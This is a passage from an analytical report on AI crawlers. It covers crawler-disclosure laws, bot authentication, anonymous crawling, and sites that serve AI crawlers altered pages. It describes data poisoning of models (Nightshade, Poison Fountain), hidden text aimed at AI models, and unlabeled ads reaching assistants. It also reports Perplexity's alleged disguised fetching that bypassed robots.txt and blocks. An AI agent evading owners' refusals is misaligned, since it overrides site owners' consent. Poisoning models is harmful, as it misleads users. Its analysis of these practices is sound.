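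California's law concerns the data more than the crawler. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* says it is unclear whether a phrase as general as "a large corpus of internet text and images" would satisfy the law.

New York's bill would require a crawler to disclose its identity and purpose to a news source before or at the time of access, partly through an accurate User-Agent string, PPC Land reports. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9934A* (2026) shows that the original version only prohibited stealth crawlers, and that an amendment added the section on disclosure. The bill would protect outlets with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York, wherever the crawler is based, according to TollBit (2026), a company that helps publishers charge AI bots.

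The bill needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature and would take effect 180 days after she signed it, according to the law firm Clark Hill. On August 3, 2026, opponents were still urging her to reject it (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations*), so the earliest it could take effect was late January 2027.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), has similar main provisions but covers every kind of website. A bot that fails to disclose its purpose, including any proposed use, meets the bill's definition of a stealth bot. More than 300 news publishers went to Washington around the start of October to lobby for the bill, according to Abu-Fadel's *More than 300 publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill* (2026).

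Both American bills rely on an accurate User-Agent string, so they would make concealment illegal without giving sites a way to tell a true name from a false one. Signatures could provide a way, but the standard is late. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* gives April 2026 as the target for sending the authentication method to the body that approves standards, but in September the group was still on version 00. The IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* slides record that the group's first meeting revealed no clear view of its scope.

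Disclosing a purpose is even harder to standardize. Meunier and Major allow a crawler to state its intent in an extra header and sign it, but the charter excludes work on a shared vocabulary for intents. Each operator would therefore have to describe its purpose in its own words, and a signature would not prove that the description is true.

### The gatekeeper objection

Nottingham reports that critics worry a standard way to authenticate crawlers could lead to every crawler having to authenticate. That would make it harder to start a new crawler, which could favor the companies already in the market. Some people also see crawlers as a check on powerful sites. For example, a large retailer that could identify a price-comparison service with certainty could block that service alone. But Nottingham adds that some crawlers have outsized power over the sites they visit, so restrictions do not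 clearly favor one side.

The working group was aware of this problem from the start. An early version of its charter, *DRAFT Charter*, stated that the design "should not introduce any new ‘choke points’" around the identity of bots. The approved text is softer, and commits the group to considering the added burden on crawlers and sites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks." Both versions also commit the group to addressing the effects on the web's openness.

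Control over crawler access is already somewhat concentrated. Chen and colleagues traced the refusals they observed to a few intermediaries, and most did not appear in any published policy. Cloudflare, which employs one of the two people who wrote the draft standard, keeps its own list of verified bots and checks visitors for many sites.

Supporters reply that the current system favors large operators even more. A small operator on rented machines loses its reputation when its addresses change, and may be penalized for what another customer did from the same addresses. Nottingham expects that separating identity from the address would help such operators compete. Meunier and Major also designed their method to work without prior arrangement between crawler and site. An operator with a domain can publish a key there without buying a block of addresses.

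This reply addresses what it takes to prove identity, but not who accepts the proof. Suppose a university group starts a crawler to build an open corpus. It can sign the crawler's requests from the first day, using rented machines. The signature will let a site recognize the crawler on its second visit, but the site will have no information about it on the first. If a CDN admits only crawlers on its own list, the group must still get onto that list. The IETF working group's charter excludes reputation, so whoever keeps the lists of approved signers could control access even if anyone is free to sign.

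Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit their request rates, without tying each request to its sender. Much of the access argument would still hold, but operators would be less accountable, since a site could not tell which of them had ignored its robots.txt. Someone would presumably still have to decide which operators qualify.

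The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to compulsory disclosure. In *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web*, Noble (2026) describes stealth crawlers as ordinary tools for collecting public data and argues that the bills against them are the real threat. This objection is weaker against voluntary signing, which operators can decline, but they will have little choice if sites stop admitting unsigned visitors.

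### A genuine crawler and a false page

The arguments for declared crawling concern what a site can know about a crawler. A signature helps a site detect a crawler falsely claiming to be GPTBot, but it doesn't help the real GPTBot detect false content on the site.

People working on the standard acknowledge this. Nottingham lists giving crawlers different content as a use case in its own right. A site might give extra information to a crawler it trusts, and remove or change information for one it doesn't. Nottingham has only anecdotal evidence but thinks sites more often remove or change information, for example to keep commercially sensitive prices from bots. Some people defend a site's right to choose what it says to each audience, while others worry about the lack of transparency, especially when the site is powerful.

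A crawler that declares its identity could still get better data from well-meaning sites. Some sites feed decoy text to crawlers they consider unwelcome, so an operator that gives its name and follows the rules may receive fewer decoys. A known company can also sign a contract that requires a publisher to supply accurate copies. But neither benefit protects the company against a site that wants to mislead it specifically.

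Sites could use the same cryptography to sign their pages. Meunier and Major already recommend that a crawler's operator sign the file containing its public keys, along with a digest (a short code calculated from the file's contents). If the kettle shop signed its product pages similarly, an AI company could later prove which page the shop had sent. That would make lying riskier, but the company still would not know whether customers had received the recall notice. To find out, someone has to request the page without being recognized as a crawler. Nottingham expects that a bot could still do this if sites cannot distinguish it from an ordinary browser.

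## The case for collecting pages as an ordinary visitor

A site that can verify GPTBot can send a false page to GPTBot and to nobody else. Anonymous crawling prevents this in principle, because the collector gives no name, sends an ordinary browser's User-Agent string, and receives whatever the site sends its readers. Many scrapers work this way to get past blocks, but the practice can also be defended as a way to protect data integrity, even for a company that has no trouble getting pages under its own name.

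### The same page for everyone

If an AI company's request looks exactly like a customer's, the kettle shop cannot show a false page to the company alone. It must either show the recall notice to both or hide it from both. Hiding it from customers brings the complaints and legal trouble that the shop avoided when it deceived only the crawler.

Sending the altered page to randomly chosen visitors does not help the shop. Suppose 1,000 visits a day look like ordinary Chrome, and 10 of them come from an AI company. If the shop alters the page for half of the visits, it deceives the company about five times and its customers about 495 times. Altering the page for fewer visits lowers both numbers but leaves the ratio at 99 customer visits for every crawler request. To improve the ratio, the shop needs a signal that distinguishes the crawler from customers.

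Real disguises are imperfect, so a site usually has some evidence that a visitor is a crawler. How much evidence it needs depends on how it wants to respond. If a visit seems 90% likely to come from a crawler, a site that wants to keep crawlers out can respond with a CAPTCHA, since a person who gets one by mistake can solve it and read the page. Cloudflare suggests such challenges to customers who do not want to block suspicious traffic outright. The kettle shop has no equally easy way to correct a mistake. If it shows a false page to such visitors, one in ten will be a customer who may buy a kettle without learning of the recall. A partial disguise can therefore deter a site from serving false pages even where it does not stop the site from refusing access.

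The argument is weaker for changes that people would not notice. A site can hide text addressed to AI models in a page and send that page to everyone with little risk to its reputation, so looking like an ordinary visitor gives a collector no protection against it.

### What an auditor sees

Proof of identity makes the problem worse in one respect, because a dishonest site can use it to hide its false page from investigators. The table shows what four visitors to the kettle shop would receive under two methods of targeting.

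| Visitor | Shop checks only the name | Shop also checks the address or signature |
|---|---|---|
| Customer in a browser | Recall notice | Recall notice |
| Researcher using GPTBot's name | Altered page | Recall notice |
| GPTBot | Altered page | Altered page |
| Collector that looks like a customer | Recall notice | Recall notice |

If the shop identifies GPTBot only by name, a researcher can detect that it serves the crawler a different page by sending GPTBot's User-Agent string and comparing the result with a browser's copy. If the shop also checks the crawler's address, the researcher gets the ordinary page both times and cannot distinguish this shop from one that serves everyone the same page.

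Chen and colleagues faced this limit in their measurements. They could claim any crawler's name, but they could not send requests from an AI company's addresses or sign requests as one. They therefore treat their count of altered pages as a lower bound on cloaking reserved for verified fetchers. They did test one verified fetcher, Anthropic's, but recorded only whether it obtained content, a block page, a refusal or an error, not whether the text matched what a browser received. Outsiders cannot run even this test through a training crawler.

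OpenAI could still catch the shop by requesting the page again without identifying itself and comparing the result with the copy GPTBot stored. It would need only a small number of these checks, so it could still identify itself for most of the crawl. The argument from targeting therefore does not show that a company should collect its whole corpus anonymously, although spot checks would miss some altered pages that a fully anonymous crawl might have avoided.

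### Pages that an honest name would cost

Anonymous collection can also fill gaps left by sites that refuse AI crawlers by name. Chen and colleagues use the term "spoofing dividend" for the access that a program regains by claiming to be a browser. They present it as a disadvantage of honesty that verification should remove, not as advice to impersonate browsers.

A crawler that proves its identity can still be shut out when a site has sold access to someone else. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, reports that antitrust counterclaims against Reddit allege that the search engines Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost access to the site on July 1, 2024. If the allegation is right, better proof of identity would not have restored their access. A model builder in their position would have to pay, go without, or collect Reddit's pages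 under another identity.

Missing pages can bias a corpus, but this is a weaker justification for disguising a crawler than the risk of being served false pages. A company that disguises its crawler to avoid deception asks only for what the site shows the public, whereas doing so after a refusal means taking something the owner has declined to give it.

### Whose web the corpus records

If a corpus is meant to record what people read, its collector should receive roughly the same pages that people do. Researchers who measure the web have worried about this for years, since they also rely on crawlers. Chen and colleagues describe studies comparing what sites show to people in different regions, to users with different profiles, to users of anonymity networks and to differently configured crawlers. They say this work established that a crawler's configuration changes what it records.

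The choice of browser may matter little. Intumwayase and colleagues (2023) compared pages under different browser User-Agent strings and found no difference on 270,000 pages before scripts ran. This suggests that sites seldom vary the initial page by browser name, which supports the case for using a browser string.

But a browser string alone does not get a crawler the page a reader sees. If a site uses scripts to fill in its pages and sends a ready-made version only to known crawlers, a collector that identifies itself as Chrome but does not run scripts could get less text than a declared crawler. To get the reader's page, it would have to run a real browser, which takes more computing power.

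Ordinary visitors also don't all see the same web. Two of the three network connections that Chen and colleagues used were in a country whose national filter blocked some sites, and changing the User-Agent string could not recover those pages. A page may also differ between a reader in Berlin and one in Boston. A company that collects pages anonymously gets one plausible reader's view, and it still has to decide which reader that should be.

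### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over undeclared crawling began on August 4, 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler to evade blocks. Some Cloudflare customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers, but they said Perplexity could still get their content.

Cloudflare tested the complaint by buying new domains that no search engine had indexed. It barred all bots in robots.txt, blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, and asked Perplexity's AI about the sites. The AI's answers included details from the pages. Cloudflare also recorded requests that had a user agent for Chrome on a Mac and came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. In the same test, ChatGPT's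 fetcher stopped when robots.txt disallowed it, and stopped again when Cloudflare replaced that rule with a block page.

There had been similar accusations before. *WIRED* had observed a machine, which it believed was almost certainly Perplexity's, visiting restricted parts of *WIRED*'s site and other Condé Nast publications, according to an excerpt in Nieman Lab's *Perplexity is a bullshit machine*.

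CyberScoop reported that Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said the bot "isn't even ours." Perplexity's longer reply, *Agents or Bots* (2025), argued that fetching a page for a user differs from crawling. Perplexity said that its assistant visits a page only when a user's question requires it, and that the company neither stores the page nor trains on it. It compared this to Google's user-triggered fetchers, which also prioritize the user's request over robots.txt. It warned that blocking such tools would create a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of a person's software.

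In its reply, Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of misattributing the traffic. Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. It said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, which would be less than 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower estimate.

Perplexity may be right about the volume. Cloudflare said only that it had identified the crawler using machine learning and network signals, so outsiders cannot check its count. Cloudflare's evidence from the test domains is stronger. When it blocked the undeclared client, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and lost details from the original pages, which suggests that the client had been supplying those details. Perplexity's longer reply does not discuss the test domains. Both companies could be partly correct if Perplexity used undeclared browsers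 for the test pages and other BrowserBase customers sent most of the traffic.

Cloudflare's test did not catch anyone collecting training data, though. Cloudflare typed the questions itself, so any fetches they prompted were made in response to a user, which is the kind of fetching Perplexity defends. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt but argued that a site should give a person's bot whatever it would give the person. That argument does not extend easily to a training crawler, which collects pages no user has requested. Perplexity also defended its conduct as a matter of access and did not say that sites were sending false pages to its declared fetcher.

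### Undeclared collection in court

Perplexity's argument that it acts for a user partly succeeded in a later case. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, and Amazon said it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity had declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

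A district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant, Comet, out of Amazon users' accounts in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on August 4. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorization. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with Comet as a tool, because Comet ran on the user's own device and that device contacted Amazon directly. Perplexity's servers only analyzed screenshots and sent back directions. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

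The decision is deliberately narrow. The court stated, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The decision would do little for a training crawler, because the crawler contacts sites from the company's own servers and no user is accessing them.

An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, helps such a crawler more because it held that scraping public data was not access "without authorization" under the same law. But according to Ropes & Gray, a district court later found that hiQ's scraping and fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

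Copyright law may be a greater risk for disguised collectors. In October 2025 Reddit (2025) sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, alleging that the scrapers had disguised their programs as ordinary people to copy Reddit's content from Google's search results. Reddit said they had scraped almost three billion results pages in two weeks. It relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The measure here was SearchGuard, which uses script tests and CAPTCHAs to keep bots out of Google's results.

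Perplexity and one of the scrapers, SerpApi, replied that SearchGuard could not control access to material that any person could read. On July 31, 2026, a federal court in New York rejected that argument and let most of the DMCA claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The court compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only a home's residents. It also held that Perplexity could itself be liable for using SerpApi's tool. The court was deciding only whether Reddit's allegations, which included the use of fake User-Agent strings, were plausible enough to continue. Still, its reasoning directly threatens anonymous crawling because it treats a barrier that admits people and stops bots as an access control protected by law.

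Google's own suit against SerpApi has gone less well. On July 20, 2026, a judge in California dismissed every claim but allowed Google to try again over search results that contain copyrighted material, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*. Google filed a narrower complaint, and in August SerpApi (2026) asked the court to dismiss it too, arguing that Google had not shown that copyright owners authorized SearchGuard. Because that argument concerns who authorized SearchGuard, a ruling for SerpApi might not protect a crawler that bypasses a publisher's own defenses.

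Identifying itself truthfully would not protect a crawler from every legal claim either. Reddit is suing Anthropic for breach of contract, trespass and other violations of state law over alleged scraping to train Claude. A federal judge returned the case to a California state court in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed that Reddit's user agreement allows bots but forbids scraping. The ruling decided only which court should hear the dispute, but a contract that forbids scraping could also bind a crawler that identifies itself.

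### Refusals, servers and stronger barriers

Even where anonymous collection is lawful, it can defeat an owner's attempt to refuse it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After learning about it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, but most did not trust AI companies to comply, and a company that hides its crawler gives them good reason not to.

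A company could crawl anonymously and still obey robots.txt by looking up the rules for its declared crawler and skipping the pages they forbid. But many sites refuse AI crawlers without saying so in robots.txt, and the company would bypass those refusals without knowing they existed. Site owners would also have to take the company's word that it followed the rules, because they could not pick out its requests.

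Site owners also could not easily ask an anonymous crawler to slow down. Liu and colleagues cite anecdotal reports of AI crawlers overwhelming smaller websites. Running a real browser can add to the load because it also requests images and scripts that a simple download program would skip. A site can complain to an operator that identifies itself. If the operator is anonymous, a small site may have to choose between paying for the traffic and blocking whole groups of visitors.

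Sites and their CDNs respond with stronger barriers. Cloudflare made its block on the undeclared client available to all customers, including those on free plans. By August 2025, more than 2.5 million websites had used its tools to disallow AI training. If more crawlers pose as browsers, sites have more reason to make every visitor prove they are human, or to put pages behind a login. Those barriers would also hinder readers, archives and independent researchers.

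Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, finds the policy question difficult. In comments published with McCarthy's article, he accepts that operators need legal power to fend off hostile traffic but expects them to claim more of it than they need. If every site could forbid visits through its terms, people could also face liability for everyday browsing.

### When a site sees through the disguise

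The integrity argument depends on the site failing to recognize the collector, and large anonymous crawls are hard to hide. Cloudflare's bot-detection system classified all the undeclared traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity as automated, and none of it passed the company's challenges. The image downloaders that Carlini and colleagues logged were identifiable by an outdated browser name. A crawl of billions of pages would give a CDN far more requests to compare.

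Anonymous crawling therefore protects best against sites that choose their response by looking for a name such as GPTBot, and less against a site that sets out to deceive AI companies and pays for good bot detection. If the kettle shop's CDN flags certain Chrome visits as automated, the shop can hide the recall notice from those visits too. The AI company would then be worse off than with a declared crawler, because it would record the false page as the one that customers see.

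## The case for giving crawlers a different page

When a site recognizes a crawler, disguised or not, its owner has to decide what to send it. The kettle shop sends a misleading page. Other owners who treat crawlers differently say they want to protect their work, protest against AI, give machines a more readable page, or sell advertising. They send anything from a plain copy of an article to code with deliberate errors.

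### Decoys for unwanted crawlers

When a site refuses a crawler, the crawler's operator learns that the site has recognized it. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) gives this as a reason to use decoys. Operators who are blocked change their methods, and the site has to detect them again.

If a site's owner has turned on AI Labyrinth, Cloudflare adds links that human visitors can't see when it detects a crawler that ignores the site's instructions not to crawl. The links lead to a network of pages that an AI model wrote in advance, so the crawler spends time and computing power on text unrelated to the site. A visitor that goes several links deep is almost certainly a program, so Cloudflare also uses the decoys to improve its bot detection.

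The decoys leave the site's own text unchanged. Cloudflare says it bases them on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, though it does not explain how it checks the model's output. Even accurate decoys distort a corpus slightly, since an essay on cell biology can appear at a bakery's web address.

AI Labyrinth carries little risk of misleading a customer, because a person mistaken for a crawler sees the normal page without noticing the hidden links. It also exempts verified crawlers, so on sites that use it, an anonymous crawler could collect more filler than a verified one.

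Tarpits are a rougher version of the same idea. Programs such as Iocaine and Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025, answer a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues say they are meant to use up the crawler's time and bandwidth. False text does this no better than true text, so an owner who only wants to use up those resources has no need to lie. Tarpit pages can still do harm by accident, since some have reached Common Crawl.

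Artists use a defense called image cloaking, which is different from cloaking a web page. Tools such as Glaze and Nightshade make small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. People see roughly the same picture, but the changes interfere with what a model learns from it. Every visitor gets the same file, so a crawler gains nothing by disguising itself.

According to research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 100 images altered with the tool Nightshade can corrupt how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a particular prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. But later studies found that such protections weaken when model builders adapt their training or enlarge the images before training.

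### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain, a project that launched in early January 2026, write on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," as Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. They agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer and prominent critic of AI, that machine intelligence threatens the human species.

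The project gives website owners corrupted material to serve to AI crawlers, including code with logic errors and other bugs. Zhang and colleagues found fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the project's code samples they examined. An unnamed insider argued to *The Register*, a technology news site, that AI has already spread too widely for anyone to stop it and that "what's left is weapons." The insider also said that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

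Poison Fountain's stated aim gives it no reason to spare a company that asks permission. If machine intelligence threatens humanity, it does so whether or not a crawler obeyed robots.txt, so this argument has little to do with a site owner's consent.

The method also depends on harming users. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a wider movement that hopes bad data will make AI systems less useful, and warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage." If the plan works, ordinary users get wrong answers first, and their frustration is supposed to hurt the companies. But the company will probably notice an error obvious enough to drive users away. A subtle bug could end up in someone's software while people go on trusting the model that wrote it.

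Data poisoning appears to be a minority interest even among people who argue about AI online. Zhang and colleagues studied Reddit communities about the dispute and found that 55.8% of the anti-AI actions people discussed targeted crawling or pretraining data, mainly through image cloaking. Only 4.6% of all the actions involved data poisoning. These figures cover what people discussed or reported doing, so they do not measure how many sites use such tools.

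### Markdown for agents

Some sites send machines a different page that is easier to process. An ordinary web page surrounds its text with layout code, menus and scripts, which a language model has to process unless someone removes them first. Markdown is a plain-text format that marks headings, links and lists with a few symbols. In February 2026, Cloudflare introduced a feature that converts its customers' pages to Markdown on request. Cloudflare's announcement of the feature took 16,180 tokens (the word fragments that models process) as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown, about 80% fewer.

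AI developers already convert pages themselves. Cloudflare argues that it is better to convert a page before sending it, because conversion by the developer wastes computation and may not treat the content as its creator intended.

The visitor's program chooses its version by stating in its request whether it accepts Markdown. The version does not depend on who is asking, so the page is not tailored. Anyone can request both versions and compare them, which the kettle shop's customers cannot do.

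The feature had a questionable default. At launch, every converted page carried a signal permitting its use for AI training, search and assistants' answers, so an owner who only wanted to help assistants read the site also signaled consent to training. Cloudflare said it would later add options to change the signal.

### Advertising to machines at TIME

In June 2026, the magazine TIME began converting all its pages to Markdown for AI systems and soon sold advertising in the Markdown versions. The first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, published in July. Mobian, an advertising technology company, writes each ad as a list of questions and answers about the brand. It then asks AI search engines the same questions to measure whether they mention the brand more often, more favorably and more accurately.

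Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, argued that an AI agent may be worth more to an advertiser than a human reader, because changing what ChatGPT says about a brand could affect everyone who asks about it. TIME has its own reason to try this. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told Digiday that on most days the site gets more visits from bots than from people, and bots do not look at ordinary ads.

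TIME had already started to limit traffic from AI crawlers. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reported in June that both publishers had begun to block all AI bots except those they approved. Josh London of Reuters complained that publishers provide more value than they receive in return. The ads give TIME a way to earn something from the bots it lets in.

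Human readers do not see these pages. Vincent Schmalbach, a German software developer who found them, wrote that "the humans who read the site have no idea it exists," according to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*. *The Register* reproduced the finding.

Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, tested more crawler names and found that the site treated them in three ways:

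- Programs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity received Markdown, whether they collected pages for training, for search or for a user's question.
- Googlebot and Bing's crawler received the same page as a person.
- The crawlers of Common Crawl and Meta received nothing.

About a quarter of the Markdown pages contained an ad between the headline and the article. On those pages, the ad made up 41% to 70% of the data. The site's policy file for AI companies disallowed Anthropic, yet its server sent Anthropic's programs both articles and ads. Lane requested the pages using the crawlers' names but not their network addresses, so the real crawlers may have received something else. But TIME and Mobian have both described the ads, so there is little doubt that they exist.

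Each ad opens with a "sponsored content" label that names the advertiser, although no rule requires one. Lane credits TIME for this but doubts that the label will reach users. Many retrieval systems cut long pages into chunks and pass the model only those that match the question. Ally's ad, for example, includes the question of which online banks charge no ATM fees, and an answer that mentions Ally first. If someone asks an assistant that question and the chunk with the answer comes from the middle of the ad, the model receives an unlabeled claim about banks from time.com. Even if the model receives the label, the assistant may leave it out of its answer.

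### Service or cloaking?

The TIME case is part of a wider argument among marketers about serving separate pages to AI. King (2026), in *Quick Tip*, defends cloaking as a way to withhold valuable material. Suppose a company spends months surveying 2,000 people in its industry and publishes the results. A competitor can ask ChatGPT to read the page and write a new version. King proposes leaving the original data out of the page sent to AI crawlers, while showing people and Google everything.

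King would also send crawlers Markdown, since some of them give up on slow pages. King advises companies to let AI systems read the pages they want cited and to hide research they want to keep to themselves, even on the same site. King accepts that a determined competitor could still copy the research by identifying its crawler as an ordinary browser.

Conductor's *What Is AEO Cloaking?* takes the opposite view. (AEO, or answer engine optimization, is the work of getting brands mentioned in AI answers.) It considers sending bots a different page or format to be cloaking, even if the purpose is to make the page easier to read. It warns that Google may penalize sites that do this, and that AI models may come to treat them as unreliable.

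Conductor has a commercial interest, since it sells a rival product and criticizes two competitors by name. It also admits that public examples of penalties are few and mostly old. Its prediction about AI models is speculation. Rob Derow of Boston Consulting Group told Digiday that the main risk to advertisers is that no rules govern how models treat such pages, and that this could change.

Conductor's better argument is that a separate copy for bots can fall out of date. If the kettle shop adds the recall notice to its main page but forgets to update the crawler's version, it unintentionally misleads every AI system that reads that version. Cloudflare reduces this risk by converting the current page when it is requested.

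Google does not consider a site to be cloaking if it shows Google's crawler the full text of a paywalled article, provided that paying readers get the same text. A faithful Markdown copy would not meet Google's definition of cloaking either, since it involves no intent to deceive. TIME's ads come closer to meeting it, since one of Google's examples is adding text to a page only when a search engine requests it. Lane calls TIME's practice textbook cloaking. But TIME sends Googlebot the ordinary page, so Google's rule does not clearly apply, and King notes that ChatGPT has no equivalent guidelines.

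### Google and the rank trackers

Some observers suspect that Google itself has begun to send false pages to unwanted bots. Rank trackers are companies that repeatedly query Google to tell clients where their sites appear in the results. Google's policies forbid such automated queries without permission. *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* (Montti, 2026) suggests that Google is feeding these companies wrong results to deter AI scraping. The headline states this as fact, but the article's summary says only that Google "may be" doing it.

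The trackers have certainly received strange results. One of these companies, Nozzle, published a study called *Poisoned Google SERPs* (search engine results pages), with data up to October 21, 2026. Nozzle counts a results page as "poisoned" if fewer than half of the sites that usually appear on it turn up anywhere in the results for that search. From September 13, the first or second page was poisoned in 22.6% of the searches where Nozzle could judge both, compared with 0.28% before. One search for a type of marketing service returned a steakhouse and USA.gov.

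Other companies noticed the problem too. DemandSphere got wrong results on 11% of its daily checks, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*. AccuRanker reported wrong results on 40% of its first desktop requests on the worst day, October 24. Semrush also reported inaccurate results, as Goodwin (2026) describes in *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools*. These percentages are not directly comparable, but a fault in one company's software is unlikely to explain so many reports.

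None of this establishes Google's intent. Nozzle infers it from the order of events, in which Google first blocked many requests and began returning swapped results a week later. That order fits deliberate deception, but it could also fit a system that gives suspected bots poorer results that take less computing to produce, without any plan to mislead them. In December, *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* (Montti, 2026) connected the disruption to Google's efforts against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. This suggests a possible motive but does not prove one. The companies supplying the figures also have a stake in the dispute because they sell the data that Google is disrupting.

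Whatever the cause, the wrong results affected people who had never sent Google an automated query. Nozzle found that a client's own site was missing from the top ten in 60.8% of the poisoned results, compared with 2.7% before. A shop owner reading such a report could conclude that her site had fallen in the rankings and start changing pages that were fine.

### Who bears the cost

Site owners have a real grievance. For 30 years, most sites let search engines use their pages without charge in return for links, as McKay and Spina (2026) explain in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*. AI companies use the same pages to train models and write answers that may not include links, and nobody asked the owners whether they accepted this change.

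Site owners also have few ways to refuse crawling. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, Liu and colleagues found limited use of the blocking that CDNs can enforce, and a disguised crawler may get past that too. An owner could reasonably argue that a decoy is the only response that has any consequence for the crawler's operator.

This justifies making the operator pay, but it doesn't necessarily justify deceiving people who did not scrape the shop, such as someone who later asks an assistant about a kettle. The table shows how five different pages from the shop could affect that person.

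| What the shop sends crawlers | What a model could learn | Risk to someone asking about the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| The normal page, plus links to accurate filler about biology | Irrelevant facts | Very small |
| A plain-text copy with the recall notice | The same facts that customers read | None added |
| A shorter copy without the recall notice | True but incomplete facts | May use a kettle with a loose handle |
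| An advertisement labeled as sponsored | The shop's claims, possibly without the label | May take an ad for independent advice |
| An invented safety rating | A falsehood | May trust a dangerous product |

Harmless filler seems the easiest to defend. Most of the burden falls on the crawler's operator, who can avoid it by respecting the site's instructions. The defense gets weaker if the filler becomes harder to recognize. Cloudflare plans to make its decoys fit better into the sites that use them. An error in a decoy about biology does little damage on a bakery's site, but on a medical site a model could learn it as the site's own advice.

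A shorter page needs a different test, because leaving something out can be harmless or dangerous. If King's company withholds its survey, an assistant won't have the results, but the company's customers are no worse informed than if it had never published them. The kettle shop would give a false impression by withholding the recall notice, even if every sentence left on the page were true.

Deliberate falsehood is the hardest response to justify as self-defense, because it puts the risk on people who did nothing to the site, and filler would waste the crawler's time just as well. A supporter of Poison Fountain could reply that a few wrong answers now are worth accepting to slow a technology that might destroy humanity, but they would need some reason to think that poisoning would slow it. Landymore says it remains unclear how many sites will join in, or whether AI companies can easily filter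 the material out. The project achieves little if the companies can filter it. Otherwise, the errors reach users well before they stop anyone from building AI.

These cases also differ in whether the site has a reason for secrecy. A decoy stops working once the crawler's operator can identify it, but a site that sends crawlers a more readable page has no reason to hide it. The site could link to the machine version from the ordinary page so readers can compare them. TIME could also link to the ads it gives AI systems, so readers would know what it tells those systems on behalf of advertisers.

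## How often AI crawlers are refused or shown a different page

The case for crawling anonymously to protect data integrity is strongest if sites often alter the pages they send to declared crawlers. If sites mostly refuse those crawlers and seldom alter pages, anonymity guards against a rare problem, and proving identity may improve the data more. TIME's ads show that at least one large publisher sends AI systems different text. Measuring how common this is means requesting the same pages under many names and comparing the results.

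In October 2026, Chen and colleagues used a method they call PARALLAX to measure how often websites refuse AI crawlers or show them a different page. They found that refusals were common and altered pages were rare, though their method could miss some of the alterations that would matter most.

### One program under sixteen names

Chen and colleagues requested each page as Chrome and under 15 other identities. Eight of these were AI crawlers, including training crawlers such as GPTBot and on-demand fetchers such as Claude-User. The rest were Googlebot, Bingbot, Firefox, two common automation tools, a research bot with an unfamiliar name, and a version of Chrome that asked for Markdown. The Markdown version differed from ordinary Chrome only in the format it requested, and the others differed only in the User-Agent string. The software and network connection stayed the same, so the researchers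 could attribute a different response to that difference.

In the main comparison, "Chrome" was the download program that copied Chrome's TLS settings, and it did not run scripts.

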